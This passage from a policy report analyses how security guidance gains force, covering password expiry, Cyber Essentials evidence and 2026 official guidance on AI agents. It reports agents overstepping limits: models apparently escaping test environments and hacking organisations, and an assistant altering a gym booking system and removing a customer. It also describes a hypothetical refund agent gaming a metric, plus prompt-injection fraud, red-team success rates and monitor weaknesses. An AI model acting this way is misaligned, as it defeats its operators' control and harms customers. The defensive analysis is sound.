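When NIST changed its advice, nobody had to change the rules based on the old version. BSI followed three years later and the payment card industry five years later. A customer's contract or a company's internal policy might have no schedule for revision. A contract that referred to NIST's latest edition, as the Texas AI statute does, would pick up a correction automatically, but one that specified "every 90 days" would not.

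How a rule became binding therefore affects how easily a later correction takes effect. A company sued in 2018 for dropping password expiry could have shown the jury NIST's new advice. But if the company had a contract with a customer that required it to change passwords every 90 days, following that advice would have broken the contract.

Expiry is also very easy to audit, because an auditor only has to check that one setting is 90. The recommended replacement is to detect compromised accounts, for example by noticing that someone has logged in from two distant places at once. An auditor would find it much harder to judge whether a company does that well. One firm in the German survey was already getting rid of expiry but reported that "the auditor still has to be convinced". The same could happen with the online retailer's refund agent. An auditor can easily confirm that a member of staff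 approves each large refund, but not that these approvals catch any fraud.

Nobody gets blamed for keeping expiry, either. If an attacker uses an old password to break into a company that recently stopped requiring changes, the security manager will have to explain that decision. Keeping the rule takes up staff time, but only a few minutes per change. Suppose the retailer has 300 employees and each change takes ten minutes, including calls to the help desk. Four changes a year use up 200 hours of work, which are not charged to any manager's budget.

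The survey only partly supports the idea that outside demands kept password expiry in use. Of the 36 participants who explained in 2023 why their firms still used expiry, five mentioned official requirements and three mentioned customers. Another four blamed their chief executive or internal policies, in one case against the advice of the firm's own security department. The most common reason, which 17 gave, was that expiry improved security. They may have believed this because official bodies had told them so for decades, but no auditor or contract required them to use it.

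Some firms also had a practical reason to keep password expiry. BSI let organisations consider regular changes if they could not detect compromised accounts, and 25 of the 66 participants who answered a question about detection had no technical means of doing it. The researchers found no statistically significant link between having such means and dropping expiry, but with only 80 firms they could have missed one.

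### Whether the old advice was a mistake

The 90-day rule made some sense in 1985, when people had few passwords to remember and computers took much longer to guess them. NIST was open about its uncertainty in 2004, and it could not reasonably have withheld advice until someone had collected millions of real passwords. It later corrected its advice publicly and explained why. Many firms responded to corrected advice. In Germany, the share of firms reporting password expiry fell by half within about three years of BSI's correction.

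That is a good defence of the original advice, but a weaker defence of how long NIST took to change it. In 1999, researchers reported that half of the people they questioned used related passwords, often with a number that went up each time. By 2010, Zhang and colleagues had measured how easily an attacker could exploit this. NIST kept the appendix when it revised its guidelines in 2011, and did not advise against expiry until 2017.

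Slow correction also happens outside official rules. Gerlitz and colleagues note that many websites still scrambled passwords with MD5 more than ten years after researchers had shown that it was broken. By contrast, encrypted web connections spread quickly. They accounted for about 32% of the pages that Firefox users visited in 2015, and nearly 80% of servers used them in 2022. These measures differ slightly, but the growth was clearly fast, and a free service had made the necessary certificates easy to get. Firms that wanted to replace password expiry got much less help. BSI suggested that they check their log files for unusual activity or buy special security products.

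## Whether the Cyber Essentials checklist reduces harm

Password expiry lasted partly because an auditor could check it in seconds. The requirements of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, are also short and fairly easy to check, and there is better evidence that they work than there was for password expiry. But ministers have overstated that evidence. They often say that certified firms make 92% fewer insurance claims, although part of that gap may exist because careful firms are more likely to join the scheme.

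### Five controls and two certificates

The scheme grew out of investigations by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, into attacks on several large organisations. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, a brochure about the scheme, the attackers were capable but their techniques were "far from cutting edge". The investigators concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing:

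- firewalls, which block unwanted connections from the internet
- secure configuration, such as removing software that nobody needs
- security updates, which fix known flaws in software
- access control, which gives people only the access they need
- malware protection, such as antivirus software

Industry bodies suggested many more controls. Officials judged each suggestion by whether it would make a tangible difference against one kind of attack, carried out over the internet with publicly known tools. They kept to the original five controls, partly because every addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

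For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself and an outside body checks its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an independent technical audit. Both certificates last a year. Since October 2014 the government has required certification from suppliers whose contracts involve sensitive or personal information, or certain technical services. The ICO has also used the scheme as a benchmark, including against Capita.

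### The Lancaster University studies

The government paid researchers at Lancaster University to test the controls. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) randomly sampled 200 software flaws from a public catalogue, 100 each from 2013 and 2014. The study covered only attacks that someone with little expertise could carry out over the internet, so they replaced any flaws that didn't fit.

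The researchers also interviewed four small firms, in finance, specialist science, web development and hotels, and modelled their networks on paper. For each flaw, the researchers judged whether it would affect each firm and whether the five controls would protect against it. They did not attack any real networks. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later journal article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, gives separate results for the flaws that affected at least one firm.

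| Effect of the five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 flaws that affected at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 131 (65.5%) | 95 (69.3%) |
| Partial protection | 61 (30.5%) | 40 (29.2%) |
| No protection | 8 (4%) | 2 (1.5%) |

In their 2015 summary, the researchers wrote that the controls mitigated "more than 99%" of the flaws in the four firms. That figure includes flaws that the controls only partly mitigated. It is also slightly higher than the table implies, probably because the researchers counted a flaw three times if it affected three firms.

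For 59 of the 61 partly mitigated flaws, "partial" meant that a firm would be safe once the software's supplier had released a fix, but an attacker could still get in until then. It is fairer to say that the controls fully protected against about two thirds of the flaws.

The researchers also reported that none of the flaws would have been mitigated without the controls. But they compared firms that applied all five controls with firms that applied none. Most of the firms they surveyed already had a firewall, and just over half already managed their security updates, so a typical firm would gain less from joining the scheme than this comparison suggests.

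The researchers also made generous assumptions about how well firms apply the controls. Such and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on "almost-perfect adherence". In a separate part of the 2015 study, they examined Superfish, insecure software that came installed on some Lenovo laptops. Ordinary updates did not remove it, yet the researchers counted it as fully mitigated if the firm's staff knew about the problem and ran Lenovo's removal tool. A small firm without a security specialist might never have heard of Superfish.

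Some firms also can't fully follow the advice. The finance firm kept multiple versions of several web browsers because its banks' websites required particular ones. The web developer needed different browsers to test its customers' sites. Telling either firm to install the latest version would not have solved its problem.

These studies give good reason to think that basic precautions block many easy attacks. But they modelled protection against flaws and gave each flaw equal weight, although criminals use some flaws far more than others. They did not measure whether certified firms suffered fewer attacks or lost less money.

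### What firms told the government's evaluators

DSIT published a larger study, the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation*, in October 2024. Consultants surveyed 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats.

This result is less impressive because organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident in their understanding of cyber security as certified ones. The evaluators suspected overconfidence, which could affect both groups. Certified organisations worried more about an attack, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others. The scheme might have taught them about the danger, or organisations that were already more worried might have joined it.

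Scheme users thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without certification. If they were right, certification itself prevented few attacks, however well the controls worked.

One result supports having a short list. The evaluators surveyed 53 organisations certified under ISO 27001, the longer international standard, but not under Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a firm can meet an elaborate security management standard and still miss some of the basics.

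### Where the 92% figure comes from

Insurance claims are the only widely quoted evidence that compares outcomes for certified and uncertified firms, and the reported reduction has grown quickly. The NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. DSIT cites the NCSC's 2023 review as reporting that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

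The 92% figure seems to have first appeared on 3 September 2024 in IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. IASME runs the scheme for the NCSC, so it has an interest in showing that the scheme works. In its announcement, IASME does not name the insurer, give the number of policies or explain how it compared the two groups. The five controls had not changed since 2022, so the rise from 60% to 92% probably at least partly reflects different groups of firms or a small number of claims.

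Ministers soon treated the 92% figure as proof that the scheme worked. The following month the cyber security minister, Clark, said in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* that the government had always believed the scheme worked but "can now prove that it does". In November 2025 another minister, Lloyd, described the scheme in *Cybercrime* (2025) as "shown to reduce" the likelihood of an insurance claim. The same month, DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) cited two sources for the figure. One was the government's count of certificates, which doesn't record insurance claims, and the other was the NCSC's own page about the scheme.

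In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked how many organisations that had reported cyber incidents were already in the Cyber Essentials scheme. Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*, replied that the government knew which organisations were certified but had no data on whether they had reported an incident, and then cited the 92% figure.

Careful firms are more likely to get a certificate, so certified firms could make far fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, with or without a certificate. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, then 1.45% of certified firms and 8.2% of the others will claim, a difference of 82%. Reaching 92% this way takes even more extreme assumptions, so the controls probably do prevent some claims, but we can't tell how many from this figure.

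Insurance terms could distort the comparison too. Small firms that certify their whole organisation can get £25,000 of cover at no extra cost, according to *Insurance Cover*, a page by the security company CyberSmart. Firms might forget they have this free cover, while those that paid for a policy would probably remember to claim. The 80% figure avoids this problem because it comes from a comparison of firms with the same policy, but IASME's announcement does not make clear whether the 92% figure does too.

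A simple comparison of firms inside and outside the scheme would also make it look less effective than it is if firms join after an attack because they are attractive targets. The government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same organisations over several years, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to improve their adherence to the five controls afterwards.

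St James's Place, a large pensions and investment company, asked more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported a fall of around 80% in security incidents. This evidence is less open to the objection that careful firms choose to certify, because the company did not leave the decision to them. However, it had no comparison group, and it credited other good practice as well as the controls.

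An insurer could run a better test by comparing the claims of firms that certified only because a customer required it, before and after they certified, with those of similar firms that faced no such requirement. There should be enough of these certified firms, since 35% of users in DSIT's evaluation gave government contracts as the main reason they first got a certificate.

### Who uses the scheme and what it omits

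The scheme can't do much for the many firms that have not joined. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) reports that 46,245 certificates were issued in the year to June 2026, about 20% more than the year before. About a third of holders went on to Cyber Essentials Plus. CyberSmart estimates that 52% of large employers had a certificate, but only 7.4% of firms with 10 to 49 employees and 1.4% of smaller firms did. The true shares may be lower, because one organisation can hold several certificates.

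Cyber Essentials has spread furthest among firms that can best afford their own security staff. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a defence think tank, said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* in 2024 that low take-up made it hard to judge whether the scheme was value for money.

The Lancaster studies also left out phishing, dishonest employees and attackers who had singled out a particular firm. In phishing, a criminal tricks someone into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that phishing hit 38% of businesses in the government's latest annual survey, more than any other kind of attack. Malware protection and access control can limit the damage from phishing, but the studies do not show by how much.

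Cyber Essentials also does not require backups, which let a firm recover its files after an attack. Narayan (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, explained that the controls are meant to keep attackers out, which backups do not do. The scheme's guidance still strongly encourages backups. Leaving them out of the requirements keeps the list short, but a certified firm without them could lose all its records to ransomware.

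### How often the requirements change

The five headings have stayed the same since 2014, but the NCSC changes the requirements under them. A revision in January 2022 dealt with home working and cloud services. According to IASME's *Important Update* (2026), the scheme is now updated every year.

The latest version of the checklist, 3.3, applies to assessments created from 27 April 2026. *Cyber Essentials changes from April 2026* explains that firms can no longer leave cloud services out of an assessment. Industrial News' *Cyber Essentials raises bar on cyber basics* reports that firms must also use multi-factor login for cloud services, which requires more than a password, and that they automatically fail if they don't install high-risk updates promptly.

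Certificates last a year, so a firm that wants to stay certified has to meet the new requirements at its next renewal, whereas the old password advice had no such deadline.

### When a checklist is likely to help

Cyber Essentials suggests three conditions under which a short checklist works well. They can be applied to other guidance too.

For a fixed checklist to work well, a few weaknesses should cause most of the harm, and the same precautions should keep working from year to year. An evaluator could test this by counting how many incidents in a recent sample the listed precautions would have stopped, then doing the same for incidents from several years earlier. A high share both times would support a fixed list. GCHQ did something like the first count before the scheme began, but only for a few large organisations.

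AI may make this condition harder to meet. CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) says the NCSC expects advanced models to make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC still recommends the basic controls, but wants firms to install updates quickly and watch for attacks. Faster exploitation would matter most for flaws like the 59 that left firms exposed until a supplier released a fix.

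The controls should also be verifiable, so that two competent assessors who examine the same system reach the same answer and a firm can't pass without taking the precaution. A requirement that laptops have the latest updates meets this test. The basic certificate is weaker than Plus in this respect because it relies on the firm's own answers. The NCSC reports a failure rate of only 1.1%, which could mean that firms fix their problems before applying or that assessors miss some. A control can also be easy to verify without reducing harm, as password expiry showed.

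The third condition is regular revision. Someone has to review the list on a fixed timetable, add new advice, remove advice that no longer works, and set a date by which users must adopt the new version. Reviews should happen more often than the threat usually changes. A yearly review may be enough for office computers but too slow for a new kind of AI agent.

A daily payout cap on the online retailer's refund agent would do well on the first two conditions. It limits the loss however the fraudster tricks the agent, and an assessor can check it by trying to exceed it. The retailer would need to review the amount only when its sales changed. A fixed list of hostile test messages would be much less useful, because a fraudster could read the list and write a message that isn't on it.

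## Official guidance for AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Cyber Essentials gives a small firm five kinds of control to apply, under headings that have not changed since 2014. Firms that deploy AI agents have nothing as short or as settled. In 2026 cyber security agencies in five countries published more than 100 recommendations on agents, and three American agencies added ten practices, mainly for companies that train and test agents. All of this guidance is voluntary. Some of these precautions would have cheaply stopped the fraud on the online retailer's refund agent, but others would cost the retailer far more than they could save.

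### NIST's consultations and workshop

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing guidance on responding to security incidents, according to *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides for a NIST workshop. NIST first sought public input. On 8 January 2026 its AI centre, then still called CAISI, asked how to secure AI agents in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, replied in *Agent Security RFI* that the field "lacks mature frameworks". It expected firms without them either to hold back too much or to press on until a serious breach forced a correction. NIST later published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, which summarises the respondents' views and sets no expectations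 for deployers.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme the centre launched in February to help agents work securely and with each other. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The guidelines were to follow "in the coming months", so the programme gave firms nothing to comply with at launch.

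Another part of NIST was working on identity, meaning how an agent proves what it is and on whose authority it acts. If the refund agent logs in with the same account as the retailer's staff, nobody can tell afterwards whether the agent or an employee paid a refund. NIST took comments on a concept paper about this until 2 April, according to Captain Compliance's *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative*. A concept paper only proposes work, so it is a weak basis for accusing a deployer of carelessness.

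On 14 May more than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents. The resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, November 2026), describes itself as a record of participants' views and of gaps that NIST might fill. Future work includes clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility for an incident, which is what the retailer would most like to know. It also includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to computer security incidents. That update could matter more than the report, because firms already use SP 800-61.

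### Advice to deployers from six agencies

More usable guidance for deployers came out on 1 May. The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it with two American agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Neither CAISI nor the UK AI Security Institute was an author. CISA (2026) told its subscribers to "read and implement" the advice, but following it is voluntary.

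The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. It recommends starting with limited access and extending it gradually. It also says that a person should approve any action that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse, and that the organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

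One example in the guidance closely resembles the retailer's case. A company uses an agent to sort customer support requests and connects it to another firm's scheduling software without checking what access that software needs. An attacker takes over the software, reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, and manipulates payments. A retailer that suffered a similar fraud after May 2026 would find it hard to argue that the fraud was unforeseeable.

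The retailer might also struggle to show that paying refunds is a low-risk task. A single refund is small and routine, but an agent that can pay thousands without a limit could lose a lot of money. The agencies recommend assessing an action's likely impact and whether the firm can reverse it, so a daily payout cap would strengthen the retailer's argument by limiting the possible loss.

The advice is less helpful about priorities. It contains well over 100 recommended practices, which range from limiting an agent's access to requiring cryptographic proof that nobody has altered an agent's code. The agencies sort the practices by audience and stage but do not rank them by how much harm each prevents. Few small firms could adopt them all. After a fraud, a customer's lawyer could probably find one that the retailer had skipped, and the retailer would then have to explain why it had chosen others.

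The material ends with a disclaimer that it is general and not legal advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also gave firms a shorter version, which New Business reposted. In it, the centre advises firms to start small and plan how they would respond if an agent failed.

### The Key Practices of October 2026

Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible, Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. On 16 October, NIST's AI centre, by then called CAISSI, responded with the NSA and CISA by publishing ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*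 (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026).

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Limit what agents can do by technical means |
| | 2. Get staff and procedures ready for an incident |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity |
| | 4. Check that the monitors work and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence |
| | 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
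| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties |
| | 9. Notify the government |
| | 10. Share information publicly |

Most of this is ordinary incident management, and the agencies refer throughout to controls in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The new parts are there mostly because an agent can act on its own and may be good at hacking. A bank validating a credit model, by contrast, doesn't have to worry about the model escaping the test. Under the first practice, firms should give each agent written limits on its task, let it reach only approved parts of the network, and build a way to stop it quickly. They should also assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

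The second practice includes drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and work with independent auditors. Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff brief them on the risks.

The agencies tell firms to score the severity of incidents and acknowledge that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they list severity scores as future work. The retailer therefore can't tell whether one wrong refund of $200 is worth reporting to the government. A small deployer would have to guess, while a large AI company can write its own scale and defend it.

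### Whether the Key Practices cover the refund agent

The agencies wrote the Key Practices "primarily" for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, neither of which the retailer has. In *Elledge*, the playground case, the family's expert had to be ready to testify that the guidelines applied to schools. An expert who wanted to use the Key Practices against a retailer would have only the tentative sentence about deployers to rely on.

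The definition of a "control incident" in the Key Practices causes a bigger problem, because it excludes the fraud on the retailer, however much money the agent pays out. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set. In a footnote, they explain that an agent obeying an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed.

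Suppose instead that the retailer judges its agent by how quickly it closes complaints, and the agent starts paying refunds above its limit because satisfied customers stop writing. That would be a control incident, and the agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. In either case, the retailer's staff could see only a jump in refunds for the first few hours, and they would need to stop the payments before they knew which definition applied. The controls in the first practice would help in both cases, so the retailer could sensibly adopt them even though its most likely loss falls outside the definition.

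NSA, a co-author of the guidance, described the practices more broadly in a press release four days later. NSA (2026) "strongly" encouraged all organisations that use the technology to adopt them, and described control incidents as significant actions outside the user's intent, which could include the refund fraud. The guidance itself had not changed, but a customer's lawyer could now show a jury that a federal agency thought the practices suitable for ordinary users. The retailer would have to reply that the press release was looser than the text. Law firms did something similar when they turned the ICO's January report on agents into firmer advice than the ICO had intended.

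### Three recommendations and what they would cost

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. An auditor can list the agent's permissions and compare them with a description of the task, but the retailer writes that description, which weakens the check. If the task is to pay refunds, the agent must be able to pay into new accounts, because 10,000 of the retailer's refunds a year go to an account other than the one the customer paid from. The agent wouldn't need that power if its task were to return money to the account it came from, and the fraudster's message could not then have diverted any refunds.

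Staff would have to make the other 10,000 payments themselves, which at $4 each would cost $40,000 a year, the same as the human check in the original example. So for this firm, a strict reading of least privilege has much the same result as a rule requiring human approval. A looser version, in which the agent can open only the order it is handling, should be much cheaper and would protect customers' data. An auditor would also have to try to make the agent exceed its permissions, since the Key Practices warn that agents find gaps that are not on any list.

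Monitoring is harder to judge because no audit can show that a monitor would recognise a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of yet. An auditor can still confirm that the retailer keeps logs, and can stage a suspicious payment to see whether an alert goes off and whether anyone responds. Capita had alerts but still took 58 hours to isolate an infected computer.

The cost depends on what the retailer means by monitoring. Suppose the $500,000 loss in the original example came from 500 refunds of $1,000 each, all to one account. Software that stops payments after the third refund to the same account might cost $3,000 a year. Having a person watch the agent at all hours, at $30 an hour, would cost $262,800 a year. The table assumes that fraud has a 10% chance of occurring each year and that staff are never fooled.

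| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly loss avoided without a payout cap | Yearly loss avoided with the cap already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff make all payments to new accounts | $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Software stops payments after three refunds to one account | $3,000 | $49,700 | $9,700 |
| A person watches the agent at all hours | $262,800 | At most $50,000 | At most $10,000 |

The software is good value until the fraudster learns to use 200 accounts. After that, the cap limits the loss. The round-the-clock watcher is a waste of money for this retailer, though a bank whose agent moves millions of dollars an hour might need one. A court would have to ask which kind of monitoring the retailer left out, because treating "monitor the agent" as a single precaution would miss this difference.

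Reporting to affected parties is the easiest of the three to check, because dated emails show when a firm told them. If there is a fraud, telling 500 customers and answering their questions might cost $10 per customer, or $5,000 in total. British law already requires a firm to tell people about a breach of their personal data if it is likely to put them at high risk.

However, failing to report can't have caused the original theft, so a customer who sued for negligence over late notice could recover only for later harm, such as a second fraud that an earlier warning would have prevented. The retailer might also hesitate to notify customers because a frank message could become evidence against it. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint has some merit, because victims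 cannot make a firm follow a voluntary reporting practice.

### Evidence on how well the safeguards work

The Key Practices are too new for anyone to have compared firms that follow them with firms that don't, but there is evidence on some of the assumptions behind them.

The largest test of whether agents resist hostile instructions was a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Across 44 realistic settings, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

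That is only about 3% of the attempts, but a fraudster can try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50% in 20 attempts and 97% in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and the participants varied in skill, but the actual results were similar. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

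Those models are well over a year old, and current ones may resist better. The competition also measured only how the models behaved, so it did not test whether payout caps or restricted accounts limited the damage. It supports those controls indirectly, by showing that a retailer should not have relied on the model to refuse.

A test result also depends on who does the testing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded against one agent 11% of the time. When experts designed new attacks for that agent, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. An auditor who ran only the older tests would have given the agent a much better report.

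The six agencies also suggest having several agents check and approve an action of moderate importance. A message that fools the first agent might fool the second too, especially if both run on the same model, and each agent might check less carefully if another is also checking. The agencies warn that one compromised agent can exploit the trust of the others. A firm that only added a second agent to approve refunds would follow the wording of the advice but might gain little.

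Human approval is not fully reliable, because people who supervise automated systems can miss failures when other tasks compete for their attention. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments that found this problem in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. The experiments came before today's AI agents, but the retailer's staff would face similar conditions. If the chance of a fraud attempt is 10% a year, they would approve about 100,000 honest refunds, on average, before the first attempt.

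*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people use Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. That may be sensible for programmers, who can often undo a bad change, but it would suit an agent that issues refunds less well, because money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back. The study did not measure how much harm users' supervision prevented.

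The evidence is therefore better for limits that work without anyone's attention than for approval by people or other agents. Approval can still be useful, because a member of staff who would approve a hundred small refunds a day without checking them might properly check ten large ones.

### Assumptions that could go out of date

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks will probably become outdated first. The six agencies want firms to plan for unexpected behaviour "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but they don't explain how to tell when that has happened, and firms are unlikely to wait. If most retailers use agents for refunds by 2028, a lawyer could still quote the 2026 advice to argue that all of them were careless. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a retailer could not defend itself just by showing that the others did the same.

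Advice that depends on people keeping up with agents is also fragile. The agencies acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, yet live human monitoring is one of the controls they recommend. As agents take on longer tasks, people have more steps to review.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that companies relied almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. The Key Practices tell firms to use both people and AI for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test its defences, and to use AI for it only where it could not harm critical systems. Johnson quotes this advice as a caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models, but it is about red-teaming. A rule that a human must read the logs could end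 up like password expiry, which is easy to audit and widely copied but has little effect on the harm it is meant to prevent.

The agencies also recommend monitoring an agent's internal reasoning and comparing its stated intentions with what it does. This works only if the model's reasoning is readable, which the developer controls, and reflects what drives the model's behaviour, which nobody can yet guarantee. A retailer that complied in 2026 might, through no fault of its own, be unable to comply after its supplier changed the model.

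It may even become hard to tell instructed actions from uninstructed ones. If one of the retailer's agents misreads a policy and tells another to pay a refund, the second agent has followed an instruction that no person gave. The Key Practices refer to direction by the operator or an "adversarial source", and the first agent isn't clearly either.

Least privilege should last longer. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle for computer systems in 1975, and the ICO relied on much the same idea against Capita. Least privilege limits the damage whether the cause is a fraudster, a badly trained model or a programming mistake, and so does the daily payout cap. The advice on how to enforce these limits will need regular revision, because agents are getting better at finding ways around them.

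### Use by buyers, auditors and insurers

The clearest documented use of agent guidance to judge a real incident comes from an agency that helped write it. On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident as an example of the unintended behaviour it had described in May, and repeated its advice to keep a person involved. The agency could not impose a penalty, but an expert witness could follow its example and compare an incident with the guidance in court.

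Auditors have begun to ask about AI under older rules. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates American power networks, raised the issue of AI tools' access to systems in its 2026 audits, under a mandatory security standard that predates the new advice on agents. In the Capita case, the ICO likewise needed no AI guidance to criticise an account with too much access. A power company could therefore face an adverse finding about its agent even if NIST never finished its agent standards.

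Vendors have been quick to use the Key Practices. In *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026), the security company Nozomi Networks matches the ten practices to the inventory, anomaly detection and visibility products it sells to industrial firms. The practices don't require these products, but a buyer who reads several such pages may come to think they do, and might then copy the vendor's list into its own policy or a supplier contract.

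Insurers' early steps have mostly concerned whether to cover AI at all. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. An exclusion gives the retailer no reason to follow one precaution over another. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead links insurance to audits against AIUC-1, a standard for agents that it introduced in July 2025 and that draws on NIST's AI RMF. Because AIUC-1 predates the 2026 guidance on agents, it is evidence that insurers may use official frameworks, but it does not show that they have adopted the Key Practices.

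By early December, seven weeks after the Key Practices came out, no contract, audit finding or insurance form requiring them seems to have become public. How they will be used is still a matter of prediction, but some routes look more likely than others. The agencies tied many of their recommendations to specific controls in the Cybersecurity Framework, which Ohio's data breach defence already names. An expert in an Ohio case could therefore use the Key Practices to explain what the framework's control on access means for an AI agent, without asking the court to accept a new standard.

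Defence contracts are another plausible route. The NSA called the guidance "particularly crucial" for groups including those who protect the defence industry's national security systems. Congress has already told the defence department to write a security framework for AI into its contracts. The department could borrow the guidance's practices on access and shutdown fairly easily, but it would be harder to turn "monitor for unexpected activity" into a requirement that a contractor either meets or fails.

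An insurer could move faster than either, because it only needs to add a question to its application form. After a short test, the retailer could accurately answer whether it limits its agent's payments and can shut the agent down. It would find it much harder to answer honestly whether it "follows the Key Practices", because most of the practices assume a company that trains models, which the retailer doesn't do. If it carelessly answered yes, the insurer could later have grounds to dispute a claim.

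## Lawsuits and liability bills over AI agents

Courts may use AI guidance before insurers do, because people are already suing over what agents did in 2026. Fryc wrote in March that courts were using frameworks such as NIST's to define the standard of care, but supported this with the playground and cruise ship rulings, which did not involve AI. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) still found few precedents on how careful companies have to be with AI or who pays when an agent does damage. The Trump administration nevertheless wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new safety rules. Two proposals in Congress would change what claimants have to prove, and guidance would matter a great deal under one but very little under the other.

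### Early rulings and product claims

PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz of two early rulings on AI systems that act for others. The rulings depended on different questions. One concerned Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. The court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that the software was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. Workday could therefore be directly liable, as well as the employers.

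In the other case, a federal court temporarily blocked a shopping agent made by Perplexity from logging in to people's Amazon accounts. The court held that the account holders' permission was not enough without Amazon's, which had not been given. The case had reached an appeals court by June. Neither court had to decide what precautions a careful firm would take, because the Workday ruling was about who could be sued and the Perplexity ruling was about whose permission counted.

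Product liability suits, where the claimant has to prove that a product was defective or lacked an adequate warning, are more likely to raise that question. According to PYMNTS, Florida's attorney general has already brought such a suit against OpenAI. Fryc expects most claims over harm by AI to take this form, as several chatbot suits have.

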